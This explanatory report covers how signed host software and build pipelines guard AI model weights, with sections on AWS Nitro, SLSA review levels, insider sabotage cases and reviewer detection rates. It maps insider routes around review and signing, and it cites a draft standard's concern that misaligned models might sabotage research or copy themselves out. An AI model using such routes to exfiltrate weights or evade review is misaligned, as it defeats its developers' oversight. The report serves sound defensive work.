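# Signed host software and the build pipeline as the remaining way to reach AI model weights

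## What remains when nobody can log in to the server

A trained AI model consists mostly of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's usage limits and monitoring, so AI companies and the cloud providers that host their models try to keep the weights out of reach even of their own staff. One of the stronger measures is to run the model on servers that no employee can log in to, so that administrators can't open a session and read the contents of memory as they could on an ordinary server.

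The server still needs software, though, and engineers keep changing it. They fix faults in the firmware, patch the kernel and speed up the program that serves the model. Their changes go through a build pipeline, the systems that turn source code into a signed host image (the complete software a server boots and runs) and deliver it to servers. Anyone who can get their own change through that pipeline can make the server read its own memory. Insiders (employees, contractors or software agents with legitimate access) are best placed to try this, along with outsiders who have stolen such access.

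RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers that a system can likely stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 their top-priority operations. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a system that has only reached SL2.

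### Why the weights lie unencrypted in memory

Encryption protects weights on a disk or network cable, but not while the model runs. To answer a prompt, a processor turns the text into numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by the weights. If one step multiplies 3 by a weight of 0.7, the processor needs the actual 0.7. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, states that a model must be fully decrypted to run. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on numbers that stay encrypted, had not matured enough for the scale and speed involved.

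So the weights stay readable in memory while the model is in service, and several layers of the host image can access them.

| Layer | Its job | Its route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the hardware; also runs the cards and AI accelerators | Runs before everything else, and some of it stays active with direct access to memory |
| Hypervisor | Divides one machine into several virtual machines | Decides which memory each virtual machine sees |
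| Kernel | Manages programs and memory inside an operating system | Can read the memory of the programs it manages |
| Drivers | Let the kernel use devices such as AI accelerators | Usually run with the kernel's privileges and carry the weights to the accelerator |
| Serving software | Loads the model and answers requests | Handles decrypted weights as its normal work |

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, usually shortens this list of software an insider could alter to reach the weights. The kernel and hypervisor outside the area can no longer read them. The program inside stays on the list because it must still decrypt the weights, and where the area is a whole virtual machine, that machine's kernel and drivers stay on it too. This is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful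 target" for an attacker who wants to insert code into the protected software before it reaches a server.

### Hashes, signatures and the chain of checks at start-up

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the file gives a quite different one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A machine can therefore check whether two large files match by comparing their short strings.

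A digital signature ties a file's hash to whoever holds a secret private key. The signer uses that key to turn the hash into a signature and distributes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the file. Code signing applies this to software. Suppose a company signs version 12 of its kernel, and each of its servers carries the company's public key. A server that receives the kernel recomputes the hash and checks the signature, and the check fails if someone altered a single byte on the way. A valid signature shows that somebody able to use the private key signed exactly those bytes, but it doesn't show that the bytes are harmless.

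Servers run such checks in sequence when they start. A small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, the boot ROM, checks the first firmware before running it. The firmware checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the serving software. An insider who swaps in a home-made kernel gets a server that will not start. An insider whose kernel has come through the pipeline with a valid signature gets a server that starts normally. (In a related process, measured boot, each layer records a hash of the next one, and through hardware attestation a chip can report those hashes to a remote party.)

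### The AWS Nitro System

The Nitro System, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched in 2017, is the best-documented example of a server that nobody can log in to. It underlies the modern virtual machines that AWS rents out through its EC2 service. AWS claims that there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory. Even staff with the highest privileges can do maintenance only through a limited set of fixed commands (administrative APIs), which AWS authenticates and logs and which give no access to customer data. Amazon names AI model weights among the data that the operator of the infrastructure must be unable to reach.

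The chain of checks begins on the Nitro Controller, the main Nitro Card. Nitro Cards are small computers inside the server that handle networking, storage and management. The controller has its own boot ROM, which starts the verification of its firmware. Keys locked in a security chip unlock the data for the next stage only if nothing has changed. Otherwise, the data stay encrypted and the server goes out of service. Meanwhile, another component, the Nitro Security Chip, holds the main processors in reset until the controller has verified the rest of the firmware. The controller then loads a signed copy of the hypervisor. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, that hypervisor has no shell, no networking stack and no general-purpose file system, so even an attacker who broke into it would find few tools.

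Because nobody can log in to a production server, AWS staff cannot debug a subtle fault there and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. AWS accepts this drawback and concludes that its testing before release has to be better. Work that an administrator would once have done on the live machine now has to be done through a software release.

AWS can use those releases to replace the entire hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, with hardly any noticeable effect. This is good for security patches, because nobody has to wait for a restart. It also means that newly signed code can take over the layer that divides up memory while decrypted weights are already in that memory.

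AWS has since made that layer harder to misuse on one family of machines. In 2026, for instances with its Graviton5 processors, it released a hypervisor component that all access to an instance's memory must pass through. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes mathematical proofs that this component keeps an instance's private data from unauthorised readers. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down an instance, and they assume a correct compiler and correct hardware. On such a server, an insider would have to alter the component or something beneath it, which is a much smaller target than a whole hypervisor. But a proof applies to only one version of the source code. The next version has the same guarantee only if the pipeline requires a new proof and builds from the source that the proof covers.

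AWS's promise is also limited to AWS's own access. An AI company that rents an instance can let its own engineers log in to it, and many do by default. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to remove all interactive access, include only trusted software, make storage read-only and put a firewall inside the instance. Since September 2025, customers have also been able to verify cryptographically that an instance runs such a configuration (AWS, 2025). AWS followed the same approach in Mantle, the engine that runs AI models for its Bedrock service. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* states that Mantle contains no remote-login tools or serial consoles and that every update to the inference software must be signed and checked before deployment. An auditor of a rented AI server therefore has to examine both the provider's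 pipeline, which supplies the hypervisor and firmware, and the pipeline that supplies everything inside the instance.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In the last quarter of 2022, AWS commissioned NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the Nitro design, and the work continued into early 2023. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims under review. Employees cannot log in to the host, and they have no way to reach customer content in instance storage and encrypted volumes, or encrypted data on the network. No administrative API can reach customer content, and every use of one requires authorisation and is logged. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

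NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims, but it relied on interviews with senior Nitro engineers and on AWS's documents (Redford and Kuan, 2023, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*). The consultants did no hands-on testing and no deep review of how AWS had implemented any component. The hypervisor, the firmware, the software on the Nitro Cards and physical security were all out of scope, and the consultants wrote that they could not vouch that the real system matched the design.

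The claim about signed software matters most for the build pipeline. Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's procedures would not let a malicious actor, even one with a Nitro developer's access, inject unauthorised functions. This strong conclusion rests on a description of the procedures, supported by the observation that everyone with authority has an incentive to prevent this. The consultants did not try to get a harmful change through. AWS had also redacted parts of the document on the Nitro Pipeline, the software that orchestrates deployments.

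NCC Group noted that a malicious compromise of Nitro would have an impact similar to that of a small hardware failure, partly because quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect. This should reassure a customer who worries about outages. But someone stealing weights needs only one server, or the few servers that hold a large model, so a compromise that is tiny by NCC Group's measure can still expose all the weights. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) still cites the 2023 review as the independent third-party check, although three years of software releases have followed it.

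### How a change reaches a Nitro server

Liguori writes that Nitro has no equivalent of "root", the all-powerful administrator account on an ordinary server. That is a fair description of the running machine, but code in its hypervisor or firmware can do much of what root does elsewhere. The release process determines what code the machine runs, so it is now the privileged path. Permission to use the administrative APIs is controlled in a similar way. According to Redford and Kuan, changes to operators' access rights go through the same kind of peer review and change control as changes to code.

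AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes a process that starts with a design document and a design review, then moves to code review. At least one other team member or stakeholder must review every change, and so must a "bar raiser", an engineer with long experience of EC2. The rule covers configuration as well as code, which matters because a harmful setting can do as much damage as a harmful program. Significant changes also get a security review from AWS's independent security team and the EC2 engineers, so an insider would aim for a change that nobody classes as significant.

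A central build service next runs automated quality and security checks on all code, and engineers cannot bypass them. The pipeline then builds the binaries, and teams run end-to-end, validation and security tests. Any failure halts the release. Such tests are good at catching mistakes and known kinds of flaw, but much weaker against a deliberate change that behaves as the tests expect and also does something they don't check for.

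The pipeline then signs the result. AWS states that the private key can be accessed only through the automated pipeline, which logs every use of it. An engineer therefore cannot build a private version and sign it. But if reviewers miss a harmful change, the pipeline still gives it a valid signature, and the log entry looks like any other.

Finally, a dedicated system deploys the software in waves across data centres and regions, and rolls it back automatically if servers behave abnormally. AWS has published timings for its typical services, though not for Nitro. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2021) reprinted an article by one of its engineers which describes code review as the last manual approval before production. A typical pipeline then waits at least one hour after the first small deployment and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, and the software reaches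 all regions in four or five business days. Teams can shorten the waits for urgent fixes, under scrutiny from very senior engineers. Usually nobody watches a deployment, and alarms on errors, delays and processor load trigger any rollback.

Releasing updates in waves and rolling back faulty ones protects against accidents much better than against theft. Even the first wave consists of production servers, some of which may hold weights. A program can read memory without causing errors or delays, and a rollback cannot recover data that has already been sent out. Getting the data off the server is a separate problem. The Nitro hypervisor normally only waits for commands, and AWS's *Passive communications design* treats any attempt by it to start communication with other components as a sign of a flaw or a compromise. But the Nitro Cards that would block the attempt receive live updates through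 the same release process.

One way to compare such systems is by the smallest number of people who could together get unapproved code running on a host that holds weights. On an ordinary server with a root account, that number is one. AWS's published review rule suggests three (the author, the reviewer and the bar raiser). That count leaves out whoever maintains the pipeline, and it drops to one if the author disguises a change well enough that both reviewers approve it in good faith.

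## Listing everyone who can change what a server runs

The count of three people for AWS covers only the official path for a change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification that grades the protection of source code and builds, warns that someone can modify code at any step, from source through building and packaging to distribution. A reliable count therefore starts with a list of everyone who has permission to change code at any of these steps.

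### The roles, link by link

The table below follows a change from its author to the running server. An auditor should take the names from the permission settings of live systems, because organisation charts don't show who kept their access after changing jobs.

| Role | What a holder can do | Where to find the names |
|---|---|---|
| Code authors | Put a harmful change into source code or a configuration file | Write permissions on every repository that feeds the host image |
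| Reviewers | Approve a harmful change | Rules on whose approval counts for each part of the code |
| Repository administrators | Switch off the review rule, or push code past it | Owner and administrator settings of the code-hosting service |
| Build administrators | Make the build machines produce something other than what the source describes | Accounts on those machines, and rights to edit build scripts and tools |
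| Users of the signing service | Get a valid signature on an image from outside the pipeline | Access rules of the service that uses the private key |
| Deployment operators | Choose which image goes to which server, including an old one with a known flaw | Permissions in the deployment system |
| Editors of boot policy | Change which signatures or hashes a server accepts at start-up | Write permissions on that policy and on the keys it trusts |
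| Editors of the key-release policy | Change what a machine must run before it receives the key that decrypts the weights | Write permissions on that policy |
| Suppliers | Sign firmware and drivers that the company installs without building them | An inventory of components that arrive already built |
| Software agents | Use any of these rights that someone has given them | Service accounts, access tokens and sessions under employees' names |

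Whoever can grant one of these rights effectively has it too, so the administrators of the company's login and permission systems belong on the list. So do people with emergency overrides. One of the 38 ways RAND identified to attack model weights is to use a less secure alternative to the normal access procedure. RAND notes that urgent bypasses are common in codebases that otherwise require several approvals.

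Repository administrators are easy to leave off the list because they may rarely write code. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* treats changes made through the ordinary interface and through an administrative interface as separate threats, since a control on the first may not stop the second. It recommends that administrators work under the same controls as everyone else and that any change to those controls get its own review.

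Software agents are on the list because they can hold the same permissions as employees. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), mainly addresses top-priority operations by the most capable states. It also covers AI models that an attacker has compromised, or that are misaligned (they pursue goals their developers did not intend). Such models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, and the draft calls them "a distinct form of insider threat".

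The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, which Thiergart and colleagues leave to later revisions. For now they rely on the large overlap between defences against such models and defences against states. For example, machines with direct access to the weights run only tested, signed code, and two people must authorise critical operations on the protected models. But requiring signed code won't stop an agent that can edit the build scripts or call the signing service.

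Agents also make the list harder to count. Ten sessions of one model, running under ten accounts, look like ten people in a permission list. Yet a single flaw in the model could affect all ten, so it is safer to count them as one insider with ten accounts. An employee who can give an agent instructions should count as a holder of its rights as well. (For AI-written code, this affects who can serve as the second person in a review.)

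### Employees who planted code

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Ohio from 2007 to 2019. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites a local report identifying the company as Eaton, a power management company. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced Lu's responsibilities and access, and he then began sabotaging the company's systems. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers, and a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The kill switch activated the next month, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. Lu had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", a name that a careful reader of the code might well have questioned.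 He received a four-year prison sentence in August 2025.

The US mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor, on 24 October 2008 after he had changed server settings without his supervisor's approval. It did not cut off his access until late that evening, according to an FBI affidavit that eWeek quotes. The Justice Department's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) recounts that he planted a malicious script that day. He had set it to start three months later, spread across a network of almost 5,000 servers and destroy all their data. A senior engineer found it five days later, embedded in a routine program.

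Both men wanted to do damage, but prosecutors have also described a theft. The Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* summarises a June 2025 indictment, which contains charges, not convictions. It alleges that Kim Kwang Jin used a stolen identity to get a developer job at an Atlanta company, and in 2022 changed the source code of two of its smart contracts (programs that control digital money) and took about $740,000. It also alleges that a second defendant, Jong Pong Ju, joined a Serbian company under an alias, and that on Jong's recommendation the company hired "Peter Xiao", another member of the group.

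These cases are an imperfect guide to weight theft. People notice crashed servers and missing money, but they may not notice that weights have been copied, because the originals stay in place. A shortage of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody tries to steal weights. The cases do show that individual developers and contractors have put hostile code into their employers' systems using the ordinary access their jobs gave them. The Serbian case also suggests that a rule requiring two people can fail, because one insider may be able to recruit the second.

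### What RAND's attackers can do

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, and asked experts how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed with each method. The table gives their estimates for the methods most relevant here, with RAND's scores converted to the percentages they represent.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Bribe, persuade or extort an insider | Place their own candidate in a job | Corrupt outside code that the company uses |
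|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less but starts with access | 60–80% | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
| State, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 60–80% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
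| State, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

These figures are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts' views on bribery, extortion and placement varied widely. The figures are for an average technology company with basic security, so an AI company with good vetting should expect lower numbers. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The jump between the second and third rows still matters, because RAND's experts thought that a criminal group with a million dollars could probably get one employee to help, but that only states could realistically place a candidate.

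Recruiting an insider may also be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for and can fit their story to the employee's beliefs. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the plan will slow it down. They can also ask for a small favour that seems harmless, then threaten to report the employee for it unless the employee does more. So an insider may help steal weights without knowing who will receive them, or even that weights are the target.

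### The smallest group that can succeed

If a crime syndicate can recruit one insider, it matters a great deal whether that person could change what a server runs without help. A reader can work this out from the list of roles.

A *route* is a set of approvals that together get unapproved code running on a host that holds weights. An approval is any permission that somebody has to use along the way, and unapproved code is code the company would have refused if it had understood it. A group succeeds if its members can supply every approval on at least one route, and *colluders needed* is the size of the smallest such group.

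Suppose a route needs an author, a reviewer and a deployment operator. Ana can write code, Ben can review it and Chen can deploy it, so the route takes three people. If Ben also gets permission to deploy, he and Ana can complete the route without Chen, even though every rule and check is still in place. The list needs names as well as job titles because a route takes fewer people than approvals when one person can supply two of them.

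Most pipelines have several routes, and an attacker can choose. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ are the smallest groups that can complete each of *n* routes, then

colluders needed = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ).

Suppose there are three routes to changing what a server runs, and they need three people, two people and one person. One person is then enough to change it. Requiring five people on the first route instead of three wouldn't help. If the company strengthens the one-person route, two people will still be enough until it strengthens the two-person route as well. RAND applies similar reasoning to code review. Its benchmark for SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly.

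To find the smallest number of people who could together approve a change, the auditor lists the approvals each route requires and names the people who can give each one. The auditor first checks whether any single person can give every approval on a route, then tries every pair, then every group of three. The auditor has to repeat the search when people change jobs, because one new permission can lower the number.

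The measure rests on two assumptions that can make a pipeline look safer than it is. It counts only people who knowingly take part, so it assumes that an honest reviewer would spot a harmful change and refuse it. It also assumes that a different person controls each account, but an outsider who has stolen two engineers' accounts can supply both approvals alone.

### An invented lab

This example uses an invented AI lab with realistic problems. Nobody can log in to its servers, and every host image is signed. Three hundred engineers, including the repository administrators, can commit code (add it to the shared source). Another 12 people administer the build machines, 4 can call the signing service, 8 administer deployment and boot policy, and 5 can edit the key-release policy. Nobody holds two of these roles or can grant themselves another. Any coding agents work under the engineers' accounts.

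The weight file is 2 terabytes, a plausible size given that RAND reported in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the file in about 27 minutes.

At the start, no step requires a second person. The pipeline automatically builds, signs and deploys whatever an engineer commits. Users of the signing service can put a signed image straight into the store that servers update from. Many employees can also download the weight file, because it is encrypted and useless without the key.

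| Route | What the insider does | People who could act alone | Colluders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Commits a harmful change | 300 | 1 |
| Build | Alters the image before the pipeline signs it | 12 | 1 |
| Signing | Signs a home-made image and puts it in the update store | 4 | 1 |
| Deployment and boot policy | Makes servers accept a home-made image and sends it to them | 8 | 1 |
| Key release | Adds a home-made image to those that may receive the key | 5 | 1 |
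| Suppliers | Puts harmful code into signed firmware or a driver | Unknown | Unknown, so counted as 1 |
| **Whole lab** | | **329, plus suppliers' staff** | **1** |

On the key-release route, the policy change makes the key-release service send the key to another machine, which runs the insider's software. That machine can then decrypt a copy of the file, which makes it a host that holds weights. The insider never touches the servers that run the model. The supplier row has a 1 because the lab doesn't know how its suppliers control their own releases, and it would be unwise to assume they do better than the lab.

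If the lab requires a second engineer to approve every commit and changes nothing else, the source code route needs two colluders, and the number of employees who could act alone falls from 329 to 29. The minimum number of colluders for the whole lab is still one, because any of those 29 can succeed without help.

Reducing the head count still helps against someone like Lu, who acts on a personal grievance. If, for illustration, each employee independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of turning against the lab, the chance that at least one of 329 people able to act alone would turn is about 28% a year. With 29 people, it is about 3%. The reduction helps less against a recruiter, who can study the 29 and approach the most vulnerable. RAND recommends head-count limits as well as the two-person rule, and at SL3 it would allow no more than 20 people to be able to copy the weights. The experts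 disagreed about how far to go, and some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens.

If every route needed two people, at least two of the 329 would have to turn against the lab in the same year, and the probability of that is about 4% under the same assumption. They would also have to hold the right roles and find each other. But a recruiter could introduce them, and the Serbian company allegedly hired its second impostor on the advice of the first. A second approver from another team, with a different manager, would therefore protect the lab better than one chosen by whoever wrote the change.

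Separating roles takes similar care. Suppose the lab stops users of the signing service from putting images into the update store, so that they need one of the eight deployment administrators to do it. The signing route then takes two people. If the lab is later short of staff and gives one of the four signing users a deployment role as well, that person can complete the route alone.

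## Requiring a second person to approve every change

In the invented lab, requiring a second engineer to approve every commit raised the number of dishonest engineers needed to attack through the source code from one to two. This gain depends on how the lab enforces the rule, since a dishonest engineer can ignore it if it is only a policy. It also depends on whether the second engineer notices a harmful change.

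### What the system has to enforce

Companies keep source code in a source control system, which stores every version of every file. Engineers work on separate lines of development called branches, and the pipeline builds releases from a protected branch. Under two-party review, the system blocks any change to the protected branch until a trusted person other than the author approves it. The *Source* part of the SLSA specification defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

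An author could get a colleague to approve a harmless change and then edit it before it enters the protected branch, so the system has to cancel every approval when anyone edits the change. An approval should also count for only one repository and branch. Otherwise, an insider could find a friendly reviewer in a project with looser rules and then copy the approved change into the host image.

Reviewers also need to see everything that will enter the branch. SLSA describes a proposal with two commits, in which the first adds harmful code and the second removes it. A reviewer who sees only the net difference won't see the harmful code, but merging both commits puts it in the branch's history, where someone could later fetch it or build from it. Merging the proposal as a single commit that contains exactly what the reviewer saw prevents this.

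An administrator who can switch the rule off can bypass all of this. In another of SLSA's examples, an administrator removes the review requirement, adds a change and then restores the requirement. Anyone who checks the settings the next day will find them correct. Changes to the rule therefore need a second person's approval too, and an auditor should ask for the history of the settings as well as their current values.

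Exceptions are another weak point. A company might exempt documentation from review and count any file whose name ends in ".md" as documentation. An insider can then add a harmful program called help.md and get a person or an automated process to run it.

Configuration and command-line flags, the options given to a program when it starts, need the same review as code. SLSA describes a build that lets whoever starts it choose options for the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. An attacker uses one of those options to insert harmful behaviour without changing the source code. Similarly, a flag that turns on a debugging feature in the serving software could expose the weights. A lab can ensure that such options are reviewed by keeping flags, settings and build scripts in the protected branch and making its machines ignore values from anywhere else.

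For sensitive directories, such as those that hold firmware or the kernel's memory management, the second person should also understand the code. SLSA suggests an optional control in which each part of the source has a named group of experts, one of whom must approve any change to it. In a lab with 300 engineers, this might reduce the number of people who could approve an insider's change from 299 to six. The insider would still need only one accomplice, but would have far fewer colleagues to recruit from. The list of experts also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it alone can add an accomplice.

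### The four levels of the SLSA Source track

SLSA (2025) combines these requirements in its Source track, a set of four levels added in version 1.2 of the specification, released in November. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What it requires | What it stops an insider from doing | What one insider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system that gives each version a unique identifier | Very little, though an auditor can refer to an exact version | Add harmful code and rewrite the history afterwards |
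| 2 | A permanent history, with a tamper-resistant record of who changed what and when | Erasing a harmful change after a release, or putting a colleague's name on it | Add harmful code and accept that the record may identify them |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the rules the organisation has chosen | Skipping a mandatory check, such as a test | Add harmful code that passes the checks |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted persons to every change in a protected branch | Changing the branch openly without anyone else's approval | Deceive an honest reviewer, or approve the change from a second account |

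Level 2 is mainly a deterrent. It may discourage an employee who expects to stay at the company, but it does little against an outsider with a stolen account or an employee who plans to leave the country. At level 3 the organisation chooses the rules, so a lab could reach it by enforcing automated tests alone. Only level 4 increases the number of people who must collude to attack through the source code.

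Even SLSA level 4 covers only versions created after a branch adopts it, so harmful code that an insider planted the year before remains. A lab that adopts the rule should therefore have someone re-examine the existing code in its most sensitive directories. If the lab later suspends the rule, even briefly, it has to count its record of enforcement from a new starting point, so the record shows when an administrator has switched the rule off and on again.

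The level also doesn't cover what happens after the code leaves the repository. When Google deploys software, for example, it checks again that the code was reviewed.

### Two accounts, or an engineer and an agent

Level 4 requires two people, but a source control system can only check that two accounts were involved. An engineer who still controls an old contractor account could propose a change from one account and approve it from the other, and the system would record the change as properly reviewed. SLSA leaves it to the organisation to make sure that nobody controls two accounts with review rights, so an auditor has to match accounts to people, for instance through staff records.

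An engineer and a software agent don't satisfy level 4 either, because only one human has agreed to the change, no matter which of them wrote it and which approved it. If the author isn't a trusted person, SLSA requires two different trusted persons to review the change, so code that an agent submits under its own account needs two human approvals.

The one exception to the rule is that an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside software packages. The definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows an engineer's instructions fits this definition poorly, because that engineer can influence what it writes on their own. SLSA's list of threats is stricter and recommends two-person review even for changes that robots write. A lab should follow this stricter advice for its host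 image, since anyone who controls an exempt robot can change the code alone.

The requirement is harder to enforce when agents work under employees' accounts. If Ana's agent proposes a change and Ben's agent approves it, the record shows two people, although neither may have read the change. One way to stop an agent from approving changes on its own is to require a physical action for each approval, such as touching a security key plugged into the reviewer's computer. The touch proves that a person was present, but not that they read the change.

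### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's question. According to the company's statement, quoted in VentureBeat, the change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

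The statement did not explain how. But xAI also promised new measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). This suggests that xAI had a review process that its systems did not fully enforce. Such a process would not meet level 3, even if most employees followed it carefully. In July, US lawmakers sent xAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, asking which checks it had introduced.

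A prompt can't make a server read out its own memory, so this incident did not endanger Grok's weights the way a kernel change could. It does show that unreviewed text can reach a production system used by the public. Users noticed the change because Grok's answers were strange.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and inviting the public to comment on changes. That helps only if the published prompt is the one that Grok actually receives.

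### How often reviewers notice a flaw

Even if a lab enforces the rule perfectly, a harmful change can still be approved. SLSA lists three problems that its specification does not currently address: two trusted people who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, and an author who tricks the reviewer with code that looks harmless. The rule's protection against a lone insider depends on how often honest reviewers notice a harmful change.

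*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them experienced software developers. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security. For 80 participants, the code contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known flaw that lets a user run their own commands on a database, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 received code that failed to reject negative numbers, which users could exploit, and only 14 (21%) found that flaw. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 of the 146 never did.

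Reviewers may miss flaws because they are looking for something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 developers and code that contained two flaws: a message that revealed sensitive data and an outdated way of protecting passwords. Of the 33 developers who received no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 who were only asked to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Across both flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, a little more than fourfold. (The paper's "eight times" refers to the odds of detection.) Adding a security checklist made no clear further difference.

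These rates may not apply well to an AI lab. The participants worked alone on unfamiliar code, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. A lab's reviewers know their own code and have more at stake. But the flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, while an insider can spend weeks disguising a flaw. The clearest lesson is that a lab should explicitly ask its reviewers to look for deliberate harm. They may rarely do so in everyday work. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

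### The "hypocrite commits"

In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers tested reviewers of the Linux kernel, the open-source kernel that most AI servers use. Under invented names, they sent the maintainers a handful of small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced security flaws. The researchers called these "hypocrite commits" and said they had stepped in before any flawed patch could enter the kernel. An earlier draft of SLSA's overview cited the episode as its example of an attempt to submit an unauthorised change.

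The maintainers had not consented to the experiment and were furious when they learned of it. In April 2021, after another member of the research group had sent poor-quality patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board reported in May 2021 that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. This is encouraging, but a handful of patches is far too few to estimate a detection rate, and ignoring a patch isn't the same as spotting its flaw. During the clean-up, developers re-examined 435 of the university's earlier contributions, nearly all made in good faith, and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing. This gives a more useful figure: about one in eleven of these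 changes contained an error that the original reviewers had missed and nobody had since repaired.

### What a second reviewer adds

If each of *n* reviewers independently catches a disguised change with probability *p*, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* = 0.3, which lies within the wide range of rates for developers without security instructions in the two experiments, a single reviewer misses the change 70% of the time. Two reviewers both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so an insider has roughly an even chance of success. Nine reviewers would be needed to reduce that chance below 5%.

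An insider may also get more than one attempt. A disguised flaw looks like a mistake, so colleagues who catch one will probably just ask the author to correct it. With two reviewers and two different attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.51², or about 74%. A lab can reduce this risk by recording the serious flaws that reviewers catch and looking for authors who produce unusually many.

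The formula also overstates how much extra reviewers help, because their mistakes aren't independent. Suppose that for half of all disguised changes, each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching the change, and for the other half, no chance. Each reviewer still catches 30% on average, but two reviewers together miss 58%, not 49%. With ten reviewers, the formula predicts that 3% will get through, but just over 50% do. An insider who knows which changes nobody catches will choose one of those, and then extra reviewers of the same kind add nothing.

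Reviewers share blind spots because they often have similar training and all read the author's description of the change. Each may also rely on somebody else to check for security problems. One developer who missed the outdated password protection told Braz and colleagues, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A second reviewer therefore helps most by doing something different from the first, such as running the code or checking specifically for new ways to read memory.

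### AI as author and reviewer

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, which leaves human reviewers with much more to read. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that code output per engineer had tripled in a year. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, review had become a bottleneck, and customers said that many proposed changes got "skims rather than deep reads". A skim may formally satisfy a two-party rule, but it makes it easy for an insider to get a malicious change approved.

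Anthropic responded by having AI agents also review nearly every proposed change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents flagged issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong (InfoQ, 2026). These figures show that the comments are usually worth reading, but not how many flaws the agents miss, because nobody knows how many the changes contained.

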